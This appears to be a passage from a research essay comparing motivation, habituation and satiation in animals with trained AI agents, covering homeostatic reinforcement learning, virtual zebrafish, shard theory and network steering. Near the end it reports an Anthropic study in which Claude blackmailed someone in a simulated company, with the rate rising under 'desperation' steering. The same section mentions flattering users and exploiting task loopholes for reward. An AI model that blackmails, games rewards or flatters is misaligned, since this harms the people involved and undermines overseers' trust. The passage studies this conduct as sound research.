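Animals seem to habituate to rewards, which complicates tests of satiation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the criteria for habituation to an animal that works for food. If the food loses its effect through habituation, the animal should slow down more within a session when rewards come every 10 seconds than when they come every 100 seconds. An agent that stops collecting food may likewise have habituated to it without being full. A researcher could check by giving the agent a strong, unrelated stimulus, which should make it collect food again only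 if habituation was the cause.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) contends that habituation requires mechanisms beyond standard reinforcement learning, because a stimulus that is irrelevant now may matter later. This is a fair objection to relying on weight changes, since a weight that has fallen does not rise again on its own over time. The objection is weaker for an agent whose activations carry over from one step to the next. Training could give such an agent a fixed rule for updating a fading memory, and it could then habituate and recover without further weight changes.

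Engineers have built fading memories into robots. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation* describes a robot whose artificial synapses weaken while a stimulus continues and recover when it stops, so the robot can detect what is new. Like Cyberslug, it shows that the mechanism works but not that reward would produce it. Smart and colleagues point out that some recurrent networks and newer state-space models, which process a sequence through a continually updated state, also rely on fading memory. The similarity is in their design, and Smart and colleagues do not report testing whether trained agents meet the criteria.

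Most language models, however, are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on any earlier part of the text. Nothing in the design makes text harder to use as it gets older. An agent built on a transformer could infer from its history that an alert is harmless, but that history would be just as available a thousand steps later. Its response to the alert might recover only when software drops the old text to save space, and the recovery would then be sudden. The response could also recover gradually if the agent had learned to give old evidence less weight.

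### Repeated inputs to language models

In the closest experiment on language models, reported in *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and then began a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". In all 13 models, the probability that the noun came next was on average 14 to 73 per cent lower after 30 repetitions than at its peak. In one model, the probability fell from 22 per cent after three repetitions to 6.5 per cent after 30. The effect also appeared in Spanish, Chinese, German and French.

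This is not yet habituation, because the probability usually rose before it fell, and Wang did not test for recovery or dishabituation. When the prediction came immediately after the repeated words, the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models tested. The models also did not simply filter out the repetition. In one of them, the repeated block's share of attention grew from 11 to 47 per cent as the number of copies increased from 3 to 30, although each copy received less.

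In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive their situation was and could call a tool named "reset_state". In every model, the first call lowered the ratings more than later calls did (by 1.8 points versus 1.35 in Grok 4), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Ratings are also weak evidence about whether an input would still interrupt a task.

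### A test for a language-model agent

Nobody appears to have tested a language-model agent against the full set of habituation criteria. A good test needs a stimulus that interrupts a task. For example, an agent might correct 300 spreadsheet records while a monitoring program sends it alerts about a backup. The agent can check each alert by opening a log, which takes several steps and never reveals a problem. The researcher would keep the weights fixed and record whether the agent opens the log, how soon it does, and how much it reads, since these measures may decline separately, as different measures of a response do in zebrafish.

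The agent receives 20 alerts, one after every five records. If its response declines, the researcher saves the run and continues it in several copies, which a biologist cannot do with a worm. One copy gets the next alert on schedule. Another corrects 50 more records without alerts and then gets one, to test recovery. In a third, the clock in the text jumps forward a week with no extra work, to test whether elapsed time matters independently of the amount of text. Deleting the old alerts from a fourth copy would show whether the decline depends on them. If the response returned after this deletion, it would not count as spontaneous recovery, because the experimenter would have erased the memory.

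To test specificity, the researcher sends an equally urgent alert about a different system. To test dishabituation, the researcher sends the agent news of a power failure elsewhere and then the original backup alert. A control copy gets a dull message of the same length instead of the news. The researcher should also send the news to agents that have seen no alerts, because it may make any agent check more. In separate runs, the researcher would vary the spacing and urgency of the alerts. All the copies should stay in the same project, because *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the place where an animal acquired it.

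The closest equivalent to fatigue is a general loss of performance in long transcripts. To check for it, some agents should correct the same number of records before they see their first alert. Others should read one sentence saying that 20 earlier alerts were harmless. If they ignore the next alert as often as agents that saw those alerts, repetition adds nothing beyond the information. The researcher should also edit some histories to show the agent checking every alert, because language models tend to repeat their own past actions. With 100 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, so detecting small differences would require more runs.

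A final copy of the agent should receive an alert, in the usual wording, about a backup that really has failed. This will show whether the agent has learned to ignore a harmless nuisance, in which case it will open the log, or has stopped noticing a fault, in which case it won't.

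## Simulated agents trained with bodily needs

Some researchers have built agents with needs that rise and fall, unlike an agent that corrects spreadsheet records. They give a simulated body levels of food and water, reward the agent for keeping those levels healthy, and let it learn its behaviour through training. If such an agent turned away from food when full, that would be better evidence than Cyberslug's programmed appetite, unless the designers had already written that change into the reward or the rules of the simulated world.

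The reward has to depend on the need in some way. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a simple reward for catching food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is to be expected, since the agent gets the same reward however full it is. When the reward does depend on bodily levels, training can produce behaviour that nobody specified. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food to regulate their internal states.

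### One learner or several

An agent with several needs can merge them into one reward and train a single learner on it, or it can train a separate learner for each need and combine their outputs just before acting. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs.

The world was a grid with four resources, each concentrated at a different corner of a square ten steps wide. The agent saw only the nine cells around it and its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The resources never ran out, but while the agent stayed with one, its other three levels declined. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn as it went.

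Both agents used Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much discounted reward will follow each possible action. The single learner had one network and received the homeostatic reward for all four needs together. The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same input as the single learner, but its reward depended on the level of only one need. The agent added the four estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total. If the food network's estimates were 3 for a step left and 1 for a step right, and the water network's were 0 and 4, the totals would be 3 and 5, so the agent would go right. Each agent had about 1.09 million weights.

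A learner usually has to act at random for a while, or it may settle on the first tolerable behaviour it finds. Dulberg and colleagues started both agents with random actions, then reduced the chance of a random action to 1 per cent over a period of between one and 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods. Even with almost no random phase, the modular agent kept its levels at least as close to their targets as the best single learners did.

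The researchers hypothesize that conflict between needs makes the agent explore. When the water network controls the agent's movement, the agent goes to places the food network would not have led it to, and the food network learns about them. If the hypothesis is right, competing drives have a use that has little to do with survival, because they keep bringing the agent to new places.

Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues simulated a bodily fault by fixing one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels near their targets, while the single learner's other levels were badly disturbed and showed no clear recovery. The researchers had expected separate modules to be less sensitive to changes irrelevant to their own tasks.

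The reward formula is another possible explanation. Suppose food is 2 units short and every other level is on target. With the exponents used in the experiment, one unit of food lowers the single learner's drive from √(2⁴) = 4 to √(1⁴) = 1, for a reward of 3. If another level is stuck 15 units above its target, the same food lowers the drive from √(15⁴ + 2⁴) to √(15⁴ + 1⁴), for a reward of only 0.03. The single learner thus loses about 99 per cent of its reward for eating while it is still learning. The modular agent's food module gets 2² − 1² = 3 in both cases. Keramati and Gutkin designed their formula so that one need could suppress another, but here the suppression is extreme. The 2022 experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of dividing the network. Training the single learner on the sum of the four separate rewards would make the comparison fairer.

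*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the work to more needs and to a variety of environments, including changing ones. The modular agents again did well, and supporting analyses suggested that their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations helped. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies to argue that objectives should be kept separate, because even a drive function with many targets reduces them to one number.

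The results weaken one possible reason for the shared-state prediction, that an agent with competing needs must reduce them to a common level in order to function. Separate channels that meet only at the point of action, much as in McFarland and Sibly's account, can work at least as well. But the designers imposed this separation, so the experiments do not show whether a single network would develop separate channels or a common state on its own.

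### Hunger, thirst and sleep in ForageWorld

ForageWorld is a harder environment, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues adapted from the computer game benchmark Craftax. The arena is a grid of 96 by 96 cells with a new layout in every episode, and the agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 cells around it. It can eat cows, which wander out from fixed points and become scarce where the agent has been eating. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near food and chase the agent when they see it.

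The agent observes its own levels of health, food, drink and energy. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce health, and the agent dies when health reaches zero. It regains energy only by sleeping. It can sleep only when energy is below half the maximum, and it cannot move while asleep. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but even good agents usually die sooner.

At each step the reward is

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

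where the sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero.

| Levels above 5 | Levels below 5 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 4 | −0.3 |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, but by their formula it is positive when at least two are.

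This reward differs from a homeostatic one in two ways that affect the predictions. Food above the threshold brings no extra reward and no penalty, so the agent's only reason to avoid overeating is the time it takes. Below the threshold, a severe shortage reduces the reward only as much as a slight one, until it begins to damage the agent's health.

As a result, the agent can earn more reward by meeting the smaller need first. Suppose food is at 4 and drink is at 1, the other two levels are fine, and each mouthful takes one step and adds one unit. The agent needs two mouthfuls of food and five of water to bring both levels above 5. If it eats first, it earns 2.3 over the seven steps. If it drinks first, it earns 1.7, because both levels stay low for longer. The satiation prediction is that the agent will act on the larger unmet need. An agent that learned this reward well might do the opposite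 whenever its life was not in danger, so a tester would have to work out which choice earns more reward before counting such behaviour against the prediction.

The agent's network has 512 recurrent units, which carry their activations from one step to the next. Training lasted 3 billion steps. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agents in new arenas.

Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, drank on 3.4 per cent of steps and slept on 26 per cent. In a new arena they first travelled in widening loops around the starting point, rather like ants and bees searching for a nest. They then switched to direct trips back to places where they had found food, much as mice in a maze do. Agents without recurrent units got stuck in small loops and died much earlier, so the behaviour depends on memory.

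Nobody rewarded the agents for searching in loops or returning to a patch, but the researchers did tune the world to encourage returning. They tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows and chose 108 because it gave a good balance between leaving patches and coming back to them.

The behaviour also appeared in stages. Early in training, agents mostly stayed near the starting point. After about 20,000 rounds of training, they quite suddenly began to travel further and trade off food against water more strategically. According to the listed settings, pruning, which removes weak connections from the network, started at the same point, so learning alone may not have caused the change.

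### How the agents chose a patch

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 choices by five agents to find out what guided the return trips. They looked at the agent 50 steps before each meal at a patch and used a regression to find which features of a patch's history predicted the agent's choice. A positive coefficient means that the agent was more likely to choose patches with higher values of that feature.

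| Feature of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | 0.53 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position | 0.09 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 |
| Past eating there | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Past drinking there | 0.01 (not significant) |

The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also tended to avoid places where they had met predators. The coefficient for time spent in a patch is negative, which means the agents mildly avoided patches where they had spent longer, although the researchers describe this as a mild preference. Together, the features fit the choices only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12, so the model leaves out much of what guided the agents.

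The regression includes what happened at each patch in the past, but not how hungry or thirsty the agent was when it chose. It also covers only trips that ended in a meal, which excludes the choice between eating and drinking. It therefore shows that the agents weighed several features of a food source, but it cannot show that their needs determined which goal they pursued.

A different analysis comes closer to showing that hunger influences where the agents go. The researchers sorted the agents' movements into short-range, mid-range and long-range modes and looked for variables that predicted a change of mode. Food level and the presence of predators were among the main predictors. But agents move in the short-range mode mostly near cows, where they eat, so food level and movement would be related even if hunger didn't influence the decision to go there.

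### Future position in the network

The researchers also tried to read the agents' plans from their activations. They trained a linear decoder on the first three-quarters of each episode to estimate the agent's position, relative to where it started, from the 512 activations at a given moment. On the last quarter, the decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

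Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of implicit planning, but two things weaken the case. First, they had also trained these agents to report their own position at every step. Without that extra objective, decoding fell to chance, so the position signal did not emerge from the survival reward alone. Second, an agent that represents its current position and heading already carries information about where it will be in 50 steps, even if it doesn't represent a destination. The researchers did not change the signal to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

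The extra objective helped the agents survive in large arenas but not in small ones. For studying drives, hunger would be more useful to decode and then alter.

### Satiation, persistence and caution

The long gaps between meals may reflect satiation, or they may arise because the agents deplete the cows and have to walk to the next patch. Water is a better test because the lakes are unlimited, and the agents still drank on only about one step in thirty. That rate fits the satiation prediction, but an agent that drank whenever it happened to pass a lake could produce the same rate.

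A researcher could easily settle whether satiation governs drinking with a simulated experiment. They could pause an agent beside a lake, copy the simulation, and set the agent's drink level to 3 in one copy and 8 in the other. If it does, the agent should drink in the first copy and walk on in the second.

ForageWorld provides almost no evidence about persistence. The agents sleep in long stretches, but the rules would encourage this in any network, because agents can sleep only when their energy is low, and sleep restores it gradually. Food and water are also often far apart, which discourages switching between them. The published analysis does not give the lengths of eating and drinking bouts, and it includes no test like the one Richman and colleagues gave their mice, with food and water side by side.

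The evidence on avoiding danger is better. Some ForageWorld agents were trained without any ability to harm predators, and they survived about as long as the others, so evasion was the main defence the agents had learned. The reward formula has no term for predators, but the agents learned to evade them because a dead agent collects no more reward.

Other agents have shown much less caution. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight thirsty mice with a simulated agent in an arena where a robot hunted them with puffs of air. Their success rates were similar, at 86 per cent of runs for the mice and about 80 per cent for the agent. But the mice hesitated at the entrance, and about 70 per cent of their paths followed the walls, while the agent took direct routes and never followed the walls. The mice visited 77 per cent of the arena and the agent visited 21 per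 cent.

Han and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. They made it more cautious by multiplying the penalties in its stored bad experiences by 200 and by discouraging actions whose value was uncertain. The overlap between the places that it and the mice visited then rose from 21 to 86 per cent. But the original agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for a puff of air, and had nothing else at stake, so a direct and slightly risky path may be sensible for it. Mice have evolved to fear far worse dangers than a puff of air. The simulated agent's boldness therefore reflects the stakes its designers set, and is weak evidence about what training can produce when death ends all future reward.

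### Fish that give up

Repeated failure can change an animal's motivation, as food and water can. Larval zebrafish try to hold their position in a current, and they judge their movement partly by what they see below them. If stripes drift forwards under a larva, it swims after them. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* describes a set-up that holds the fish in a gel but leaves its tail free. In the normal condition, each swim shifts the projected stripes backwards, as if the fish had moved forwards, while in the futile condition swimming has no effect on the stripes.

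Yu Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that fish in the futile condition struggle for tens of seconds and then go passive for about as long. When a swim fails, neurons that release noradrenaline fire and gradually activate non-neuronal cells called radial astrocytes, a type of glia. Calcium builds up in the astrocytes with each failure. When it reaches a critical level, the astrocytes activate inhibitory neurons that stop the swimming. The researchers showed that the astrocytes suppress swimming by destroying some of them and artificially activating others.

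The calcium level tracks how much effort the fish has wasted. It is an internal state, since the fish stops swimming although the stripes have not changed. The behaviour resembles habituation, but it depends on the outcome of the fish's own actions, because the same stripes do not make the fish give up in the same way when swimming works.

In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual fish to do something similar. Its body has six segments joined by five motors, and it receives images and information about its joints. The fish earns an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own predictions, and its task gives it no food or points.

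The computation uses two world models, which are networks that predict what the agent will sense next if it makes a particular movement. The old model comes from a world in which swimming works, and its weights stay frozen. The new model keeps learning in the futile world, where the virtual fish's head is fixed in place. When the agent struggles, the old model predicts that the stripes will shift and the new one learns to predict that they won't. When the agent rests, the two models largely agree. The mismatch ε is the squared difference between their predictions, and the reward is

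r = |average of recent ε − current ε|

The agent therefore gets the most reward when its current mismatch differs from the level it has recently been used to. It gains by resting after a long struggle, and vice versa.

For example, suppose the mismatch is 1 during struggling and 0 during rest, and the average starts at 0 and moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current mismatch at each step. (The printed formula moves it 99 per cent of the way, which would leave it almost no memory, so the weights are probably swapped.) At first, the reward is 0.99 for struggling and 0 for resting. After 69 steps of struggling, the average reaches one half and the two rewards are about equal. After 200 steps, the reward is 0.86 for resting and 0.13 for struggling.

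This reward scheme does not by itself make struggle or rest last, though it seems to encourage giving up after a decent effort. Once the average reaches one half, an agent that switches rapidly between struggle and rest earns about 0.5 per step. An agent that alternates in bouts of about 220 steps, letting the average swing between 0.1 and 0.9, earns only about 0.36. Keller and colleagues write that the averaging rate and the shape of the reward determine how often the agent switches. In this simplified version, the best policy after the first struggle is to switch as fast as possible. Long bouts would have to come from something else, perhaps the body's mechanics or the way the recurrent network carries its activity forward. Comparing the lengths of the agent's bouts with those of real fish would therefore be a good test of persistence.

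### What emerged in the virtual fish

The agent learned to switch between activity and passivity within 10 million steps, and kept switching. Keller and colleagues also trained agents on four established kinds of intrinsic reward, including one for encountering things that a world model predicts badly. Those agents tried various strategies before becoming either permanently active or permanently passive. During the tests, the agents always made the average movement that their policy specified instead of sampling one, so random action choice cannot explain the switches.

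Much of this pattern comes from the design. Keller and colleagues took the absolute value in the formula specifically to encourage the agent to return to both states from time to time. They also subtracted a penalty for forceful movement so that the agent would try being passive. The old world model came from an earlier agent, which they had trained with a conventional reward for swimming to a target and allowed to rest on arrival. The virtual fish in the futile world had no outside goal, but the researchers had built their knowledge of what fish do there into its reward. Training had to find a way to control the body, the timing of the switches, and an internal state that could support them.

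That last item is the most interesting for the comparison with animals. A ForageWorld agent observes its hunger at every step, but the virtual fish's inputs don't include a running average of past mismatches, so its network has to track that average in its own activations to predict reward well. Keller and colleagues argue that the network should therefore contain units with the same functions as a real fish's noradrenaline neurons and astrocytes, with some signalling failures and others adding them up.

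They looked for such units by comparing the network with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes from the brains of real fish. They aligned the recordings at the moments when the fish became passive, averaged them, and matched each cell with the network unit whose activity correlated best with its own. The trained agent captured nearly all the variation that one fish's brain can predict in another's. It was also the only model to score best on both behaviour and brain activity. The other models included an untrained network, agents with other rewards and a simple controller based on the circuit that Mu and colleagues proposed.

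Matching the recorded cells is easier than their number suggests. Activity around these switches is so similar across fish that the correlation between animals is close to 100 per cent, so the averaged recordings probably contain only a few basic patterns, such as a slow build-up and a brief burst. A network only needs units with those patterns, because each cell can be matched to the unit that fits it best. The reward also contains a failure signal and a slow accumulator, because its designers modelled it on the fish. Finding the accumulator in the agent would have been more surprising if the reward had not included one.

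Even so, the result supports a modest version of what the slug experiments suggest. When an agent's reward depends on a slowly changing quantity that it cannot observe, training can give it an internal state that follows that quantity. Keller and colleagues compared activity but did not alter it, so it is still unknown whether this state causes the agent to give up. Mu and colleagues could activate astrocytes and see whether the fish stopped. The equivalent test for the virtual fish would raise the activity of the accumulating units early in a struggle, without changing what the agent sees. If those units play the same role as the astrocytes, the agent should give up too soon, and holding their activity down should keep it struggling.

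## Looking inside trained networks

Keller and colleagues found activity in their virtual fish that resembled activity in real fish, but they did not alter it to see what it did. A search for goals inside a network requires both finding relevant activity and altering it. Researchers often look for information in a network by training a probe, a decoder like the one that estimated the ForageWorld agents' position from their activations. A successful probe is like a recording from a neuron. To test what the activity does, researchers can alter it, which is called steering and is like making the neuron fire.

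### Shard theory

A group of AI alignment researchers developed shard theory in 2022. According to the theory, training an agent with rewards produces many influences on its actions, called shards, which are each triggered by certain situations, rather than one objective that the agent pursues everywhere.

Shard theory's standard example is a baby who drinks juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, such as reaching for a juice pouch in view. Later the baby learns to turn around for a pouch behind it, and eventually to plan ahead. Together these tendencies form a juice shard, which favours plans that lead to juice. It does not favour plans for getting reward itself, because thoughts about reward did not help the baby get juice and so were never strengthened. An adult with such a shard might refuse an electrode that stimulated the reward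 circuit directly, since using it would mean drinking less juice.

Shard theory began as an account of human values, but its proponents hope to use it to predict an agent's goals from the situations in which training rewarded the agent. The agent should pursue each goal most strongly in similar situations. This is close to the prediction that goals have no fixed ranking, except that shard theory emphasises the situation, while the slug's choice also depends on how much it has eaten.

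Some readers noticed a resemblance to accounts of how the lamprey, an eel-like parasitic fish, decides what to do. In one popular account, different regions of the lamprey's pallium, the outer part of its brain, specialise in different behaviours, such as fleeing or clinging to a rock. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the surroundings and the animal's internal state. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia suppress every behaviour until they release the one with the strongest signal. This is much like McFarland and Sibly's idea that behaviours compete for control of the muscles, but it also identifies the brain structures involved. The account makes shard theory more plausible for animals, but a trained network has nothing like basal ganglia unless training happens to produce it.

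Critics of shard theory have complained that its true claims are mostly old ones under new names, and that everyone already expected neural networks to respond to context. Salt-starved rats are a more specific problem for the theory. They are drawn to signals that predict extremely salty water, which rats normally find unpleasant, so past reward cannot easily explain the attraction. One of the theory's proponents conceded that this counts against a version based on learning alone. Keramati and Gutkin's formula accounts for the attraction better, because it makes the value of salt depend on the present shortage. Shard theory therefore implies the satiation prediction only if the agent's needs affected its reward during training, so that hunger became part of the situation that activates the influence.

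### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of these ideas. The network it examines moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. It has 3.5 million weights and no memory, so it chooses each step from the current picture alone. Other researchers had trained it for a study of goal misgeneralization, giving it 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese that always lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

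Mini and colleagues put the cheese in other parts of the maze. Sometimes the mouse went to it, and sometimes it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. The mouse found its way competently in both cases, so this was goal misgeneralization and not a failure to solve mazes.

To find out what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two separate at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. They also fitted a regression that used the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the square where the paths separate to the cheese, measured both along the path and in a straight line. Its predictions were right in 82.4 per cent of the mazes held back for testing, which is nearly two-fifths fewer errors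 than always predicting "cheese".

The straight-line distance is the most informative factor. If an agent has a single objective and discounts later rewards, its choice should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on the straight-line distance. Yet the straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even when Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. Seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit, as shard theory would suggest. However, an agent with one objective might behave the same way if it estimated walking distance poorly.

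Supporters of shard theory also point out that heading for the corner was never enough to earn the reward in training, because the cheese could be anywhere in the block. The network had to combine a general tendency to go up and to the right with a tendency to approach nearby cheese.

### Eleven channels

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By inspecting the channels, Mini and colleagues found eleven that tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these eleven with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely step at the square of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position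 of the cheese, though they evidently carry something else as well.

Mini and colleagues could often steer the mouse towards a particular part of the maze by setting the corresponding activation, just one of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a high value. They measured how well this worked by the typical probability that the network gave to each correct step on the way to a chosen square. Averaged over the squares of medium-sized mazes, this was 0.65 when they changed one channel and 0.70 when they changed all eleven. At 0.65 per step, the mouse has only a 1 per cent chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong turn, although it can correct its mistakes. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

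They also recorded the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference while the mouse was moving made it much less likely to approach the cheese, and adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there. Both interventions worked when combined. This suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the mouse separately, as shard theory proposes, and counts against the shared-state prediction for this network. But the mouse has no needs that rise and fall, so little in its training would have led the network to develop a shared state.

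### Belief or desire

It is debatable whether any of this is motivation. A channel that is active where the cheese is may encode a belief about the cheese's position rather than a desire for it. Telling a thirsty person that the water is upstairs will send them upstairs without making them any thirstier.

Some of the results fit this objection. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it did not make the mouse approach the cheese more often, which makes sense if the network had already detected the cheese. Members of the team replied that any motive must consist of parts that are not motives themselves. They also thought that the channels feed different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. This is a reasonable view of what a motive might consist of, but it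 doesn't identify which part of the network determines how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse.

A pattern of activity would be a better candidate for desire if it changed whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner while a probe could still read the cheese's true position. The slug passes a test of this kind, since the same stimulus to a nerve makes it turn in opposite directions depending on the activity of its feeding network.

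In a later experiment on the maze network, researchers removed all the walls and trained probes to detect whether the maze contained cheese. In most layers, the probes were almost perfectly accurate wherever the mouse was. Yet the cheese noticeably changed the mouse's movements only when the mouse was fairly close to it. As the mouse approached, the presence of cheese also made a larger difference to activity in the later layers. The network therefore carries information about distant cheese that has little effect on the mouse's movements. The later layers, where distance begins to matter, are probably the place to look for something like desire.

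### One set of channels for several keys

A network with several targets has to represent which one comes next. Researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The order of the keys is always blue, green and red. The researchers put each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same simple maze and compared the network's activations. The same channels, rather than a separate set for each item, responded to all four in almost the same pattern over time, but at different levels.

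To test whether the level determines the target, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one item in each arm. They added the same number to every activation in a layer and recorded what the agent collected.

| Layer changed | Amount added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
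| An earlier layer | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| The same earlier layer | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

Changing a single number was therefore enough to replace one target almost completely with another, and the agent usually still found its way. The levels do not match the targets in a simple order, though. The researchers had to lower the activity in one layer and raise it in another to send the agent to the red key, and they could not predict which amounts would work.

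The first row is also a case of goal misgeneralization. Without locks the keys are useless, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem. It went for the blue key instead, because that had always been the right first step in training. Like the maze agents of Brown and Young, it had a nearly fixed ranking under the one condition its designers had trained it in.

In an ordinary game, activations are strongly negative across the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When it collects an item, the values around that item jump to nearly zero. Over one game, the average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The researchers interpret the negative values as suppression of later targets, which lifts as the agent completes each step. If so, adding a positive number would make activations at the start of the game resemble those at a later stage, when the green key is next.

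Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. They set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross and left the fourth unchanged. The agent always went to the fourth arm, and when they shuffled the items, it still avoided the altered arms, whatever was in them. If negative values held a target back, removing them should have made those arms more attractive. It seems simpler to suppose that negative values mark places where the agent still has something to do, and disappear once it has done it.

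Either way, collecting an item removes the activity associated with it, which is a little like satiation. But the activity stops because the item is no longer in the image, not because anything in the agent's body has changed.

The key-collecting network resembles the slug's switch between approach and avoidance in that the level of activity in a shared set of units or cells affects what the agent or animal pursues. In the slug, however, hunger changes that level while the smell stays the same. The network's layers carry nothing over from one step to the next, so the same picture always produces the same activations, and the network cannot have an internal state like hunger. The experimenters in effect supplied one from outside. Their result shows that ordinary training can produce a network in which changing one activity level switches the target, but not that training will also produce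 an internal state that changes that level.

The results also call for caution because the work covers one game and mostly one saved version of one network, and details of the channels changed between versions. The steering also pushed activity outside its usual range. When the researchers altered single locations in a channel, most of the successful changes needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. A network may respond to such values through routes it never normally uses. The experiment with zeros is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

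### Emotion concepts in Claude

Unlike the maze networks, a language model can use its running text as memory. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model has "functional emotions", meaning states that work like emotions. They did not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes the study and compares its results with what psychologists know about emotion.

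The Anthropic researchers found 171 patterns of activation, or vectors, that each reliably accompany an emotion concept such as curiosity, frustration or desperation. The vectors reflected how positive or negative the context of a conversation was. They also predicted whether the model would flatter users, blackmail someone or exploit a loophole in a task to earn reward.

To test what the vectors do, the researchers steered the model in a simulated company where it could use blackmail. According to Goldenberg and Gross, it normally did so in 22 per cent of cases. When the researchers strengthened the vector for desperation and weakened the one for calm, the rate rose to 72 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

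These figures are good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour. The researchers changed both at once, so the figures do not show how much each contributes alone. They also do not show whether desperation is a shared state like the excitation of the slug's feeding network. If it is, strengthening desperation alone should change several kinds of choice, for example by making the model more willing both to cheat on a task and to accept a risky offer. If desperation is also part of a drive, it should fall when the model gets what it was trying to get.

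Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors are emotions of any kind. They point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear varies between people and occasions, so a fixed vector for fear may represent the concept of fear rather than the state. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "emotion", but it matters less for a comparison with simple animals. Serotonin makes slugs less avoidant in a fairly consistent way, and that consistency is no reason to doubt that it changes their state.

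Goldenberg and Gross's other objection, that Claude shows no sustained reorganisation of the kind emotion causes in an animal, is more important here. Fear narrows an animal's attention, speeds up its decisions and changes what it is ready to do, and these effects last for a while. They think Claude's emotion vectors influence the next piece of text just as any other feature of the context does. They do not insist that emotion requires a body, and they accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion.

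They base this partly on the design of the model, which performs the same sequence of computations for every piece of text. The design alone doesn't establish their claim, because the slug's wiring also stays much the same between meals, and its behaviour changes because the activity in the wiring does. In a transformer, the weight given to each earlier part of the text depends on the model's activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its attention. The model also reuses results that it computed for earlier text, and these could carry a state forward. Experiments are needed to show whether either of these happens.

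An experimenter could give a language-model agent a programming task that it repeatedly fails, which should raise the activation of the vector for desperation. The agent would then succeed and move on to an unrelated task, such as sorting invoices. If the activation returns to normal as soon as the subject changes, the vector tracks the current passage. If the activation stays high and the agent takes more improper shortcuts with the invoices, the model has a lasting internal state.

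Steering would allow a stricter version of this experiment. The experimenter could strengthen the vector during the programming task and then stop. Any later effect might come from the words the agent wrote while steered or from the stored results of its computations. To find out which, the experimenter could keep the same text and have an unsteered copy of the model recompute the stored results. If the effect remains, the words alone are enough to sustain it, and if it disappears, it depended on the original stored results. The answer would also help explain why some language-model agents drift away from an assigned goal during long tasks.

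### Reading goals from networks

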